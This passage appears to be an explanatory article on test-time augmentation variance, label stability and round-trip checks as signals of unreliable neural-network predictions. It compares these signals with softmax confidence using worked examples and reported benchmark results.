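# Augmentation variance and round-trip checks as signals of unreliable neural-network predictions

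## What the two signals measure and how they are judged

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, which developers fit to examples with known answers. The network then makes predictions for new inputs, such as the class of an object in a photograph, the distance to each point in a scene, or the state of a fluid a moment from now. Developers can use a test set with known answers to measure how often the predictions are wrong. Once the network is in use, the correct answers are unknown, and the error rate doesn't show which predictions to set aside. The network's own output is also of limited help. Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* that basic networks either give no estimate of certainty or give one that is too high or too low.

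Augmentation variance and round-trip checks can both flag unreliable predictions without known correct answers. Augmentation variance measures how much a prediction changes when the input changes in a way that should not matter. A round-trip check maps a prediction back to the input side and measures how far the result is from the original input. A perfect predictor would pass both tests, so a failure means that something has gone wrong somewhere. Passing is weaker evidence, because a predictor can be consistently wrong, and how much weaker depends on the task.

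Researchers usually divide the causes of error into two kinds. Data (aleatoric) uncertainty comes from noise and missing information in the measurements, so even an ideal network could not remove it. Model (epistemic) uncertainty comes from shortcomings of the network, such as gaps in its training data, and shrinks with better training. Researchers disagree about which kind augmentation variance measures, but they can compute and test the signal without resolving this.

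### Altering the input

Test-time augmentation means running a trained network on several altered copies of one input, such as flipped, rotated or slightly noisy versions, and comparing or averaging the outputs. Many people average them in the hope of a more accurate prediction. The method requires no changes to the network and no additional data. In *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation*, Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues (2020) studied two sets of alterations for photographs, one that produced 30 copies of each image (two flips times five crops times three zoom levels) and one that produced 128.

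Test-time adaptation sounds similar to test-time augmentation, but it changes the network. A system can use both. *Test-Time Adaptation for Non-stationary Time Series* (2026) describes a market forecaster that computes augmentation variance on recent data. When the variance exceeds the 80th percentile from validation, the system refreshes some internal averages and skips its usual weight updates.

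A warning signal uses the spread of the copies' outputs instead of their average. For a numerical output, augmentation variance is the mean squared distance of the copies' outputs from their own mean. Geometric changes must first be undone on the output, since a mirrored photograph yields a mirrored output. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), which concerns outlining structures such as blood vessels, describes the procedure: alter the image, run the network, undo the alteration on the output, then compute the variance at each pixel. It uses six versions of the image: the original, two mirror images and rotations by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. These changes only rearrange pixels. A rotation by seven degrees would require interpolation between pixels, and the resulting blur would affect the variance.

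Because classifiers return a probability for each class, one can also average the probabilities over the copies and take the entropy, −Σ p log p, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when the classes share it evenly. This entropy reflects both uncertainty in each copy's prediction and disagreement between copies, whereas variance measures only the disagreement. Suppose every copy gives a pixel a probability of 0.55 of being vessel. The average is 0.55, the entropy is 0.688 (the maximum for two classes is 0.693) and the variance is zero. If half the copies give 1.0 and the other half 0.1, the average and the entropy are the same, but the variance is 0.20.

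Label stability is a cruder measure, the share of altered copies on which a classifier keeps its original label. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, compute it over six mild changes (rotation, brightness, noise, contrast, blur and JPEG compression), so one changed label gives a stability of 5/6. They pair it with confidence deviation, the average absolute change in the top class's probability. This measure is also limited, because a prediction that changes from "cat" to "dog" at the same 90% confidence has a deviation of zero.

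All of this assumes that the alterations don't change the correct answer, but it is easy to choose ones that do. Shanmugam and colleagues show a photograph labelled "palace" for which the average over altered copies gives "dome", because crops favour small and off-centre objects. When averaging changed one common classifier's label for a photograph in the ImageNet collection, the new label was wrong a little over a third of the time. Averaging also assumes that the mean prediction over the copies is close to the prediction for the unaltered input, and *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (2026) reports that this assumption failed systematically on small medical images. Some of the spread may therefore come from the alterations and have little to do with the network's error on the original.

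### Why agreement is not accuracy

Even with harmless alterations, the spread is only part of the error, and a short derivation shows which part. Let the true value be y, let the K copies give p₁, p₂ and so on, and let m be their mean. The error of each copy splits in two:

pₖ − y = (pₖ − m) + (m − y)

Now square both sides and average over the copies. The cross term is 2(m − y) times the average of pₖ − m, and that average is zero by the definition of a mean. What remains is

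mean squared error over the copies = variance of the copies + (m − y)²

Augmentation variance is the first term on the right. The second term comes from error that all the copies share, so comparing the copies cannot reveal it. Two invented sets of estimates for a point 10 metres away show how much the two terms can differ.

| Four depth estimates (m) | Mean | Variance | Squared error of the mean | Mean squared error |
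|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.0, 12.1, 11.9, 12.0 | 12.0 | 0.005 | 4 | 4.005 |
| 9, 11, 10, 10 | 10.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The estimates in the top set all lie within 10 centimetres of their mean, but that mean is two metres off. The bottom set has a hundred times the variance and its mean is exactly right, so a user who reviewed only the high-variance set would miss the two-metre error.

The identity also gives the signal some support. Because the squared shared error cannot be negative, the mean squared error is at least as large as the variance, so when predictions for the augmented copies are widely scattered, at least some of them must be wrong. Tight clustering alone does not show whether the predictions are right. The identity does not guarantee that augmentation variance tracks error from one input to the next, which requires the shared error to be small or to rise and fall with the variance.

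A study must also choose which prediction's error to compare with the spread. *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Dense Regression* (2019) uses the error of the original, unaltered prediction, because that is the one people will go on using. The identity applies to that error only on average, and only if the original behaves like one more copy.

### There and back

A round-trip check uses a second model or a known process to reconstruct the input from a prediction, then compares the reconstruction with the original input. The distance between the two is the round-trip discrepancy. Some authors call the check reverse consistency.

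*Round-Trip Consistency* (Scheinker, 2026) gives a clear version of the round-trip check for simulated physical systems. One network can step a system forward or backward in time, depending on a flag. Starting from two consecutive known states, it runs forward some number of steps, then runs back the same number from its own predicted end point. The discrepancy is the mean squared difference between the two starting states and the two states it returns to. The calculation does not need the true future states.

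Scheinker describes the check as necessary but not sufficient, because errors on the two legs can cancel. For example, an object's true shift between two images might be 5 pixels to the right, or +5.

| Forward estimate | Backward estimate | Discrepancy | Error of the forward estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| +7 | −7 | 0 | 2 |
| +7 | −5 | 2 | 2 |
| +5 | −7 | 2 | 0 |

With estimates of +7 forward and −7 backward, the round trip shows no discrepancy even though the forward estimate is off by 2. With +7 and −5, the backward estimate is correct, so the discrepancy equals the forward error. With +5 and −7, the forward estimate is correct and the discrepancy is a false alarm. In general, if the forward estimate is off by a and the backward estimate by b, the discrepancy is the size of a + b. Unrelated errors cancel only by chance, but cancellation is much more likely when the errors share a cause,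 such as a repeating pattern that causes wrong matches in both directions.

If the backward step is a known physical process, b is zero and the cancellation disappears, but the process may erase some errors before the comparison. When both steps are learned, the discrepancy can be used to bound the error if the backward model meets certain conditions.

### Training a model to predict the error

The main rival to both signals is a learned error predictor: a model, or an extra output of the same model, whose training target is the size or probability of the error. Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression*, describe a common recipe for numerical outputs. The network returns an estimate m together with a variance v, and training minimises

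½ log v + (y − m)² / 2v

A large v increases the loss through the logarithm, and a small v increases it greatly whenever the estimate misses. Setting the derivative to zero shows that, for a fixed miss, the loss is lowest when v = (y − m)². Over many examples, v therefore settles near the typical squared error for inputs of that kind. An example for classifiers is ConfidNet, an add-on that estimates the probability the network gives to the true class.

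Such a predictor can in principle detect errors shared across the altered copies. If a network puts every glass door two metres too far away, the predictor's labelled training examples include that error, however closely the network's outputs for the altered copies agree. However, the predictor needs labels and depends on future inputs resembling the labelled ones.

| Signal | Extra passes per prediction | Labels beyond the network's own training |
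|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | none | none |
| Augmentation variance, label stability | one per altered copy | none |
| Round-trip check | one return trip | none in use; a learned way back needs its own training |
| Learned error predictor | usually little or none | correct answers to train on |

Maximum softmax probability, the probability a classifier gives its top class in one ordinary pass, is the usual baseline because it needs no extra computation. Augmentation needs the most, and Kalita and Singh put their six changes at 8 to 15 times the compute of the baseline. In Scheinker's simulations, checking one forecast depth doubles the compute needed for the forecast.

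### Four measures on ten predictions

In this example, a network has estimated ten depths, and an estimate counts as wrong if it differs from the true depth, measured later, by more than a metre. The table lists the estimates in order of increasing augmentation variance, so the most trusted come first. Item D is the confident but wrong estimate from the earlier depth example, with a variance of 0.005 and an error of two metres. In each row, the last three columns show the results of keeping that row's estimate and all those above it.

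| Item | Variance | Error (m) | Wrong? | Error rate among those kept | Mean error of those kept | Mean error if kept in the ideal order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.2 | no | 0% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.002 | 0.1 | no | 0% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.004 | 0.4 | no | 0% | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.005 | 2.0 | yes | 25% | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| E | 0.02 | 0.3 | no | 20% | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| F | 0.03 | 0.5 | no | 17% | 0.58 | 0.35 |
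| G | 0.06 | 0.6 | no | 14% | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| H | 0.2 | 1.5 | yes | 25% | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| I | 0.4 | 0.7 | no | 22% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| J | 0.9 | 3.0 | yes | 30% | 0.93 | 0.93 |

**AUROC** is the probability that the signal ranks a random wrong prediction as less reliable than a random correct one. Three wrong and seven correct items make 21 pairs. Among the wrong items, J has a higher variance than all seven correct items, H than six of them and D than three, so 16 of the 21 pairs are ranked correctly and the AUROC is 0.76. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking scores 1.

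Ties count as half. This matters for coarse signals such as label stability, which can take only seven values over six changes. Ties can also affect the baseline, maximum softmax probability. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) found that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds many top probabilities to exactly 1. For one image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, this cut the baseline's AUROC from 0.949 to 0.859. A signal that outperforms the rounded baseline may therefore do so only because of the rounding.

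The **risk-coverage curve** is the error-rate column read from bottom to top, as the user sets aside more and more of the least trusted predictions. The error rate is 30% when all items are kept and 14% when seven are kept (a coverage of 70%). Setting aside more items then raises the error rate for a while, back up to 25% at four items, because correct items are removed while D, which is incorrect, remains.

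People often condense the curve into the area under it, here about 0.15 as an average over the ten rows. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that this number puts far too much weight on confident mistakes. D alone supplies more than 70% of it, and had D been the most trusted item its contribution would have been 2.7 times as large. Their alternative divides the accepted mistakes by all ten predictions, not just by those kept, and depends only on AUROC and accuracy:

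(1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ (1 − accuracy)²

For the ten items this comes to 0.050 + 0.045 = 0.095. Moving D to the top would multiply its contribution by about 1.5.

An older disagreement is whether the score should reflect the classifier's accuracy. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) avoids risk-coverage curves because a more accurate network gets a lower curve even when its confidence scores are no better at spotting mistakes. Jaeger and colleagues want the score to include accuracy because some scoring methods change the network and therefore which mistakes it makes. Their example is ConfidNet, which had a better AUROC than a baseline that averages over random deletions of parts of the network. But the baseline also made the classifier more accurate, and on the CIFAR-100 photographs it had the smaller area under the risk-coverage curve, 0.067 against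 0.073. The disagreement matters less for augmentation and round-trip signals because they don't change the network. As long as users keep the original predictions, competing signals are judged on the same set of mistakes.

**Rank correlation** (Spearman's) measures how closely the order of the items by variance matches their order by error, without dividing predictions into right and wrong. It ranges from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. For n items without ties, the formula is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. The squared differences here add up to 38, of which D contributes 25, and the correlation is 0.77.

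**Sparsification error** is a similar measure for outputs with a value at every pixel. One removes pixels in order of estimated uncertainty and tracks the mean error of the rest, then repeats this in order of true error. The sparsification error is the gap between the two curves, and lower is better. In the table it is the distance between the last two columns, which averages 0.14 metres. Dividing by the overall mean error, as Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues do, gives 0.15. No fixed value counts as good. In a synthetic test with the same amount of noise at every input, even the exact noise distribution scored 0.59, because the inputs did not differ in uncertainty and so could not be ranked by it. When the noise varied with the input, the exact distribution scored 0.23.

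They also advise against rank correlation because they found values near zero throughout. This advice is somewhat doubtful, because the exact distribution had a rank correlation of 0.03 on their varying-noise data. Larger noise should generally come with larger errors, which would put the correlation well above zero. Their sparsification results also suggest that it should be higher.

### Ranking, size and unfamiliar inputs

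All four measures depend only on the order of the variances, so multiplying every variance in the table by a thousand would not change the results. That order is enough for a user who only has time to check three estimates, but a robot that has to keep half a metre clear of a wall needs the size of the error. The variance does not give that size directly. Item H, for example, has a variance of 0.2 and a squared error of 2.25. Someone has to use labelled data to fit a calibrator, a simple function that turns the raw signal into a predicted error. A signal can also rank well and be poorly calibrated, or the reverse, as Jaeger and colleagues point out for confidence scores. Among the ten items, giving each one a 30% chance of being wrong would be perfectly calibrated but would not rank the items at all.

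The choice of test therefore depends on how the signal will be used. *Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials* (2023) studies networks that approximate the physics of interacting atoms. It uses rank correlation because the aim is to find where such a network's errors are largest and collect new training data there. It tests calibration separately.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is also different from detecting errors, because a model can be right on an unfamiliar input and wrong on a familiar one. Jaeger and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that separates apes from bears. An ape of a breed missing from the training data is unfamiliar in some sense, but the classifier may well label it correctly, and flagging it would discard a correct prediction. A test that scores only outlier detection also does not measure whether a method catches mistakes on ordinary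 apes.

Their measurements support this. One well-known detector of unfamiliar inputs uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training data. On CIFAR-100, when the unfamiliar images came from another dataset, this detector did better than maximum softmax probability, with an area under the risk-coverage curve of 0.222 against 0.255 (lower is better). When the new images were unseen varieties of classes the network had learned, it did worse, with 0.158 against 0.070.

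## Classifying photographs: stability compared with the network's own confidence

Label stability and augmentation variance need extra passes through a classifier, so they are worth computing only if they catch mistakes missed by the baseline, maximum softmax probability, which needs no extra passes.

### The 2018 proposal

Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018), in *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, proposed that a correct label should survive natural changes to a photograph better than a wrong one. They defined natural changes as those that could occur in ordinary photography without altering what the picture shows. They illustrated this with two photographs from STL-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The classifier's top probability is the same for both, but it labels one wrongly. Its probabilities vary widely across altered copies of the wrongly labelled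 photograph but hardly change across copies of the other.

They used five changes: a mirror image, a slight horizontal blur, conversion to grey, more contrast, and a small adjustment of the brightness curve. They measured how far a changed copy's probabilities q had moved from the original probabilities p with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when the two outputs are identical and grows as they move apart.

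On its own, this divergence was no better than maximum softmax probability, a baseline that needs no extra computation. With an STL-10 classifier that was right about 70% of the time, the mirror image gave an AUROC of 0.809, compared with 0.807 for the baseline. The other four changes did worse, and conversion to grey gave only 0.708.

They got the improvement by training a small second network, which they call a detector, to predict whether the classifier was wrong. Its input was the classifier's raw class scores for the original photograph and all five altered copies, sorted so that the original's highest-scoring class came first. They trained it on labelled photographs that had not been used to train the classifier, because a classifier makes unusually few mistakes on its own training images. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.846.

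Some of that gain could have come from the labels rather than the copies, so a detector that used only the original photograph's scores is a more useful comparison. It reached 0.814, which leaves a gain of about 0.03 from the copies. The copies added 0.016 on the CIFAR-100 photographs (from 0.848 to 0.864) and 0.009 on ImageNet (from 0.866 to 0.875). They helped more with unfamiliar inputs. When Bahat and Shakhnarovich held back two of the ten STL-10 classes and used the detector to flag photographs from those classes along with ordinary mistakes, the copies raised the average AUROC from 0.716 to 0.762.

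The detector received every copy's scores, and it isn't clear whether it learned to average them, to measure their disagreement, or both. Bahat and Shakhnarovich did not compare it with a simple average, and later results suggest that this omission matters.

### Six mild changes and a combined score

Kalita and Singh did without the trained detector and asked whether stability itself adds anything to the network's confidence. Their six changes are deliberately small: a rotation by two degrees, 10% more brightness, 10% more contrast, faint noise, a light blur, and JPEG compression at quality 75. They combine label stability S and confidence deviation D into one score,

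C = ½ S + ½ (1 − D)

where a higher value should mean a more reliable label. Choosing the weights on separate data instead of fixing them at one half made no difference to the results.

The score is easiest to follow from the logits, the raw class scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. Suppose a three-class network gives a photograph logits of (4, 3, 0), which correspond to probabilities of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. One altered copy gives (3.6, 3.5, 0) and keeps the label with a probability of 0.52. Another gives (3.4, 3.6, 0) and switches to the second class with a probability of 0.54. For these two copies, S is 0.5, D is the average of 0.20 and 0.18, and C is 0.65. The copy that changed the label adds less to D than the copy that kept it. Kalita and Singh tried versions of D that account for a change of class. The best raised the AUROC for frozen convolutional networks by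 less than 0.01, far too little to match the baseline.

The amount a change altered the pixels was a poor guide to how often it flipped the label. On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression altered the pixels about half as much as extra brightness did, but it flipped 21.7% of the labels, compared with 2.8% for brightness. On OCTMNIST, a set of retinal scans only 28 pixels wide, the two-degree rotation left every image unchanged, so only five of the six changes had any effect.

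A vision-language model classified 420 images, 360 of them altered, as a check that the changes preserve the right answer. It gave the original class every time. No human rater confirmed this, and the check left out the retinal scans.

### Why a flip depends on the margin

Two quantities determine whether a copy can change the label. The logit margin γ is the gap between the highest and second-highest logits for the unaltered photograph, which is 1 for (4, 3, 0). The logit displacement Δ is the list of changes in the logits between the original and the copy. Its size, ‖Δ‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Kalita and Singh prove that a label flip requires

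γ ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖

To see why, call the winning class w and suppose that class j overtakes it in the altered copy. In the original, w led j by at least γ, so the changes must have closed that gap:

Δⱼ − Δ_w ≥ γ

The left side is at most |Δⱼ| + |Δ_w|. For any two numbers a and b, (a − b)² is never negative, and rearranging this gives (a + b)² ≤ 2(a² + b²). Applied to the two changes, it gives

|Δⱼ| + |Δ_w| ≤ √2 √(Δⱼ² + Δ_w²)

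The last square root includes only two of the logits, so it cannot exceed ‖Δ‖, which includes all of them. Chaining the steps gives the result. The proof makes no assumptions about the network or the type of alteration.

The table applies it to the photograph with logits (4, 3, 0) and a margin of 1.

| Displacement | New logits | √2 ‖Δ‖ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.4, +0.5, 0) | (3.6, 3.5, 0) | 0.91 | kept |
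| (−0.6, +0.6, 0) | (3.4, 3.6, 0) | 1.20 | flipped |
| (+0.6, −0.6, 0) | (4.6, 2.4, 0) | 1.20 | kept |

The displacement (−0.4, +0.5, 0) cannot flip the label, because √2 times its length is 0.91, which is below the margin of 1. The same is true of any other displacement of that length. For (−0.6, +0.6, 0), the value exceeds the margin and the label flips. The reverse displacement, (+0.6, −0.6, 0), is just as large but widens the lead to 2.2, so a large displacement can flip the label but does not always do so. No constant smaller than √2 would work, because (−0.5, +0.5, 0) gives a value of exactly 1 and leaves the two classes tied.

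### When stability only repeats confidence

The network's ordinary output already contains the margin between the top two logits, so stability can add information only through the displacement, meaning how the logits move when the photograph is altered. Suppose a network gives two photographs the same logits, (4, 3, 0), but only one of the predicted labels is correct. Confidence is the same for both, so stability can help find the error only if alterations tend to move the logits differently for misclassified photographs than for correctly classified ones.

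Kalita and Singh turn this into a redundancy condition. If the displacements are independent of correctness among photographs with the same original logits, then

P(correct | logits, S, D) = P(correct | logits)

This holds because S and D are computed entirely from the original logits and the displacements. Under this condition, no score that combines S and D with the logits can have a higher AUROC than the best possible score from the logits alone.

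To test the condition, they divided the photographs in each run into ten groups with similar margins. Within each group, they measured how well the average size of the displacement separated correct labels from wrong ones. Over 84 runs, the AUROC averaged 0.515, barely above chance, and exceeded 0.5 in only 37. Label stability did little better within the groups, at 0.535. So the alterations moved correctly and wrongly labelled photographs by about the same amount, and the labels that flipped were mostly those with small margins, which already rank low by the network's own confidence.

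The test is somewhat weaker than the condition it is meant to check. It holds the margin roughly fixed but not the other logits, and it measures the size of a displacement but not its direction, which determined whether the table showed a flip or a wider lead. Label stability does reflect direction, and its near-chance result makes this omission less worrying. In all 84 runs, Kalita and Singh used networks whose main layers they had not trained on the images in question, so the test doesn't directly cover networks trained on those images from start to finish.

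### Results on ordinary images

The full comparison covers 201 runs on clean images, meaning those without added corruption or attack. Most of the networks were frozen, meaning Kalita and Singh kept the layers trained on ImageNet unchanged and trained only a final layer on the new images. The natively trained networks learned CIFAR-10 from scratch. The mixed collection contains 13 convolutional and transformer designs, and each ensemble combines five final layers on top of one shared network.

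| Networks | Runs | Maximum softmax probability | Combined score C | Label stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 48 | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Frozen transformers | 36 | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Natively trained on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| Mixed collection of 13 | 39 | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
| Ensembles of final layers | 36 | 0.854 | 0.786 | 0.678 |

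The combined score performed worse than maximum softmax probability in every family, although it takes much more computation. For the frozen convolutional networks, the deficit was 0.057 (95% interval 0.043 to 0.073), and the combined score did worse in all 16 pairings of network and dataset. In the other four families, it did better in 9 of 153 runs, six of which used transformers on STL-10.

Label stability was a worse signal than the network's own confidence, and combining the two brought no useful improvement. Kalita and Singh fitted a simple model that predicts correctness from the top probability and the margin. Adding label stability changed its AUROC by 0.001, and adding confidence deviation as well changed it by −0.001.

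A second signal would be most valuable for catching confident mistakes. Each run had about 600 predictions with a top probability of at least 90%, and about 15 of them were wrong. Among these 600, label stability scored 0.508, which is about chance, while the margin scored 0.773. Ties probably explain some of this weakness, since a confident label usually stays the same under all six changes, leaving hundreds of predictions tied for the top score. But the combined score, which has far fewer ties, reached only 0.692.

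Stronger changes to the photographs made the combined score worse at exposing mistakes. Kalita and Singh tested five strengths on the natively trained networks, and the score's AUROC fell from 0.903 at the mildest to 0.755 at the strongest.

Stability can also mislead someone who uses it to judge a whole network. One final layer, trained for only 50 steps, was right on 79% of images, but its average top probability was 26%. Its probabilities were so close to even that the alterations hardly changed them, and its average combined score was 0.945, almost the same as the 0.955 of a fully trained layer.

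These experiments mostly used small images, and they used the larger ImageNet designs only as frozen networks. Within that range, the results are consistent enough to recommend starting with the top probability or the margin when ranking ordinary predictions. Kalita and Singh found stability more useful when noise or an attack had made the network's confidence misleading.

### Averaging the copies instead of comparing them

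One score based on altered copies beat maximum softmax probability on clean images, although Kalita and Singh had predicted before running some of their experiments that none would. They averaged the probabilities over mirror images and two-pixel shifts and used the confidence of the averaged prediction. On the natively trained networks, this score reached an AUROC of 0.939, against 0.920 for the single pass and 0.904 for the combined score. In the mixed collection, it only equalled the single pass, at 0.865, but it was far ahead of the share of copies that agreed on a label, which scored 0.742.

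Two invented photographs show how averaging can succeed where disagreement fails. Each has four altered copies, and there are only two classes.

| Photograph | Probability of the original label in each copy | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.75, 0.90, 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.00625 |
| B | 0.55, 0.56, 0.54, 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.00005 |

If the average confidences are roughly right, the label for A is wrong 15% of the time and the label for B is wrong 45% of the time. But B has much lower variance, so a user who ranked the photographs by variance would wrongly trust B more. Label stability doesn't distinguish them either, because no copy of either photograph changes label. Calculating the variance subtracts the mean, which removes the level of confidence, and that level is the main difference between these two photographs. Averaging the confidence across copies keeps the level and smooths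 out some of its accidental variation.

Kalita and Singh explain their result similarly, arguing that averaging improves the estimate of the probabilities, while agreement only provides a second, noisier measure of the same quantity. This seems plausible, but their redundancy condition doesn't establish it. The average, like agreement, depends only on the original logits and the displacements. If the condition held for mirror images and shifts, averaging could not beat the best possible use of the original logits either. The gain of 0.019 must therefore arise either because the top probability leaves some information in the logits unused, or because correctly and wrongly labelled photographs respond differently to mirroring and shifting. The fixed-margin test cannot distinguish between these explanations because it used the other six changes and frozen networks.

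Bahat and Shakhnarovich's detector gained very little from the original logits beyond what the top probability gave, but it gained more from the copies, which hints that the network responded to them differently. The detector may have used the average across the copies as much as the disagreement between them. If so, the 2018 gain would be compatible with the poor performance of stability scores in 2026.

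The same contrast appears when the predictions come from several networks instead of several copies of an image. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, a 2026 study of images from inside the throat and gut, compared the entropy of an ensemble's prediction with the variance between its members and with the confidence of a single network. It scored each by the area under the accuracy-coverage curve, where higher is better. Entropy scored highest, but only slightly above the single network's confidence, with 0.996 against 0.994 on familiar data and 0.786 against 0.779 after a change in image resolution.

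### When averaging helps and when it hurts

Averaging can also fail, and recent studies disagree sharply about how often it helps. *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction* (Shanmugam, Lu and colleagues, 2025) studies classifiers that return a set of possible classes instead of a single label. These conformal classifiers use labelled calibration data to make the sets large enough to contain the right class at a chosen rate, such as 95%. Smaller sets are more useful if they still meet that rate.

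On ImageNet, averaging predictions over random crops and mirror images cut the average prediction set from 5.6 classes to 4.9 at the 95% level, and from 37.8 to 31.7 at the 99% level. The choice of weights mattered more with a wider range of 12 changes, some of which can make the label wrong. Shanmugam and colleagues learned the weights from a fifth of the labelled validation data, and these gave no weight to blurring, shearing or reduced sharpness. Across 18 comparisons, an unweighted average beat the original method in 11, tied in 3 and did worse in 4.

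This benefit doesn't carry over directly to finding mistakes. Averaging often lifted the correct class from a very low rank to a somewhat higher one, for example from 200th to 100th, which shrinks a conformal set but leaves the top label unchanged. Averaging had corrected the top label for only 3% of the photographs whose sets became smaller.

*I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* reports much worse results. It tested four networks on three sets of medical images, averaging predictions over 50 copies of each image with random flips, rotations of up to 15 degrees, crops, colour changes and blur. Accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 cases. One network's accuracy on images of bowel tissue dropped from 87.0% to 55.4%. The only improvement was on skin lesions, where accuracy rose from 74.2% to 75.8%.

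For the convolutional networks, the largest losses appeared with just one altered copy, and adding more copies recovered only part of them. This suggests that the alterations shifted the predictions consistently in the wrong direction, since averaging would have removed random scatter. The paper attributes the losses mainly to batch normalisation, a step inside many networks that rescales signals using averages recorded during training. These networks had trained on unaltered images, so the recorded averages did not suit the altered ones. Batch normalisation can't be the whole explanation, because a simple linear classifier without it also lost 7.7 percentage points on blood cells. Re-estimating the recorded averages improved results on the blood cells but worsened them on the bowel tissue.

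The setting was also unusually unfavourable to averaging. The images were 28 pixels wide, so a crop or a 15-degree rotation changed much of the picture, and developers often train networks on altered copies to prepare them for such changes. The study measured accuracy and calibration, not error detection, but its results are a good reason to test a set of alterations on labelled images before relying on the average. When there are few copies, including the unaltered image is a precaution that takes little extra computation. With one altered copy, it reduced a small network's loss on the bowel images from 37.0 points to 8.6.

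### A certificate that the label will not flip

The flip inequality also has a practical use that needs no altered copies of a new photograph. Kalita and Singh use it to certify that a label will probably survive all six changes. The user starts with a calibration set of photographs, which need no labels, and for each one computes

R = √2 × the largest ‖Δ‖ over the six changes

The user then chooses a tolerated failure rate β and sorts the n values of R from smallest to largest. The threshold is the value at position (n + 1)(1 − β), rounded up. With 1,000 calibration photographs and β = 5%, it is the 951st value. A new photograph receives a certificate if its margin is above the threshold. Checking this takes a single ordinary pass through the network.

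The inequality implies that a certified photograph can flip only if its R is at least as large as its margin, and therefore above the threshold. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the calibration set, its R is equally likely to fall at any position among the 1,001 values, so the chance that it lies above the 951st calibration value is at most 50 in 1,001, or just under 5%.

Kalita and Singh tested the guarantee in 84 runs, and it held in all of them, usually by a wide margin. At β = 5%, 23.2% of the photographs were certified, and on average only 0.02% of all photographs were certified and then flipped.

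The guarantee limits the share of *all* photographs that are certified and then flip, not the share of certified photographs that flip. For the frozen convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, only 1.2% of photographs were certified at this setting, so a limit of 5% would have held even if all of those had flipped. The limit is much more informative for the transformers on STL-10, where 63.5% were certified.

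The certificate guarantees only that a prediction is stable, so a wrong prediction can receive one. If a network gives a photograph of a cat logits of (9, 1, 0) for dog, fox and cat, the margin is 8, and the wrong label could easily be certified. The network classified 98.9% of certified photographs correctly, against 82.6% of the others, but this difference comes from the certified photographs' larger margins. The certificate is a cutoff on the margin, so it ranks photographs exactly as the margin does. The calibration adds a principled way to choose the cutoff when the aim is to avoid flips, but a user who wants to limit mistakes still needs labelled examples to choose it.

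### Independent benchmarks

Maximum softmax probability is also hard to beat in broader tests of failure detection. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* compared nine confidence scores on six sets of medical images, and none of the more advanced methods consistently outperformed the softmax baseline. These methods included ensembles, random deletions inside the network, and ConfidNet, which is trained to estimate the true class's probability. Methods that were better calibrated or better at detecting unfamiliar images were not reliably better at detecting mistakes.

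Kalita and Singh cite Jaeger and colleagues and a study of 523 ImageNet classifiers for the similar conclusion that elaborate methods rarely beat simple confidence scores. A newer benchmark, *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification under Realistic Distribution Shifts* (Steinmetz, Frouin and colleagues, 2026), is less favourable to softmax because, by Kalita and Singh's account, no single score dominated across its settings.

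These comparisons support the stability result only indirectly, because most of the rival methods don't use altered copies. But they make the result less surprising, since several more elaborate signals also failed to improve on the top probability.

Bahat and Shakhnarovich's trained detector looks like an exception, because it beat softmax for all six STL-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers they tried. Unlike ConfidNet, it takes the outputs for altered copies as input and is trained to predict whether the classifier's label is wrong. A fairer test of disagreement would first give such a detector the average output over the copies, then add the spread and measure whether the detector catches more errors.

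## Classifying under noise, attack and changed class frequencies

On ordinary photographs, label stability mostly duplicates the information in the top probability. It is more likely to add information when something has distorted that probability. *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring* (2025) describes mistakes by chest X-ray classifiers that such a check might catch, namely confident, wrong predictions that change under small alterations to the image.

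Comparing predictions across altered copies of an image can expose confident mistakes caused by noise or deliberate attacks, because changing the pixels again can partly undo the noise or attack. It is less useful for mistakes caused by a bias inside the network, such as a learned tendency to predict common diseases, because the bias affects every copy in much the same way and the predictions disagree little.

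### Why a blurred copy exposes noise

CIFAR-10-C consists of the CIFAR-10 test images with 19 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and simulated weather, each at five strengths. Kalita and Singh used it to test the networks they had trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. Across all 19 kinds, their combined score (the average of label stability and the steadiness of the top probability) had an AUROC of 0.828, slightly below the 0.835 of maximum softmax probability.

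The combined score beat the logit margin by 0.05 to 0.11 on the four kinds of noise. But it was about 0.04 worse than the margin on blurred photographs, and close to the margin or below it on weather and digital damage.

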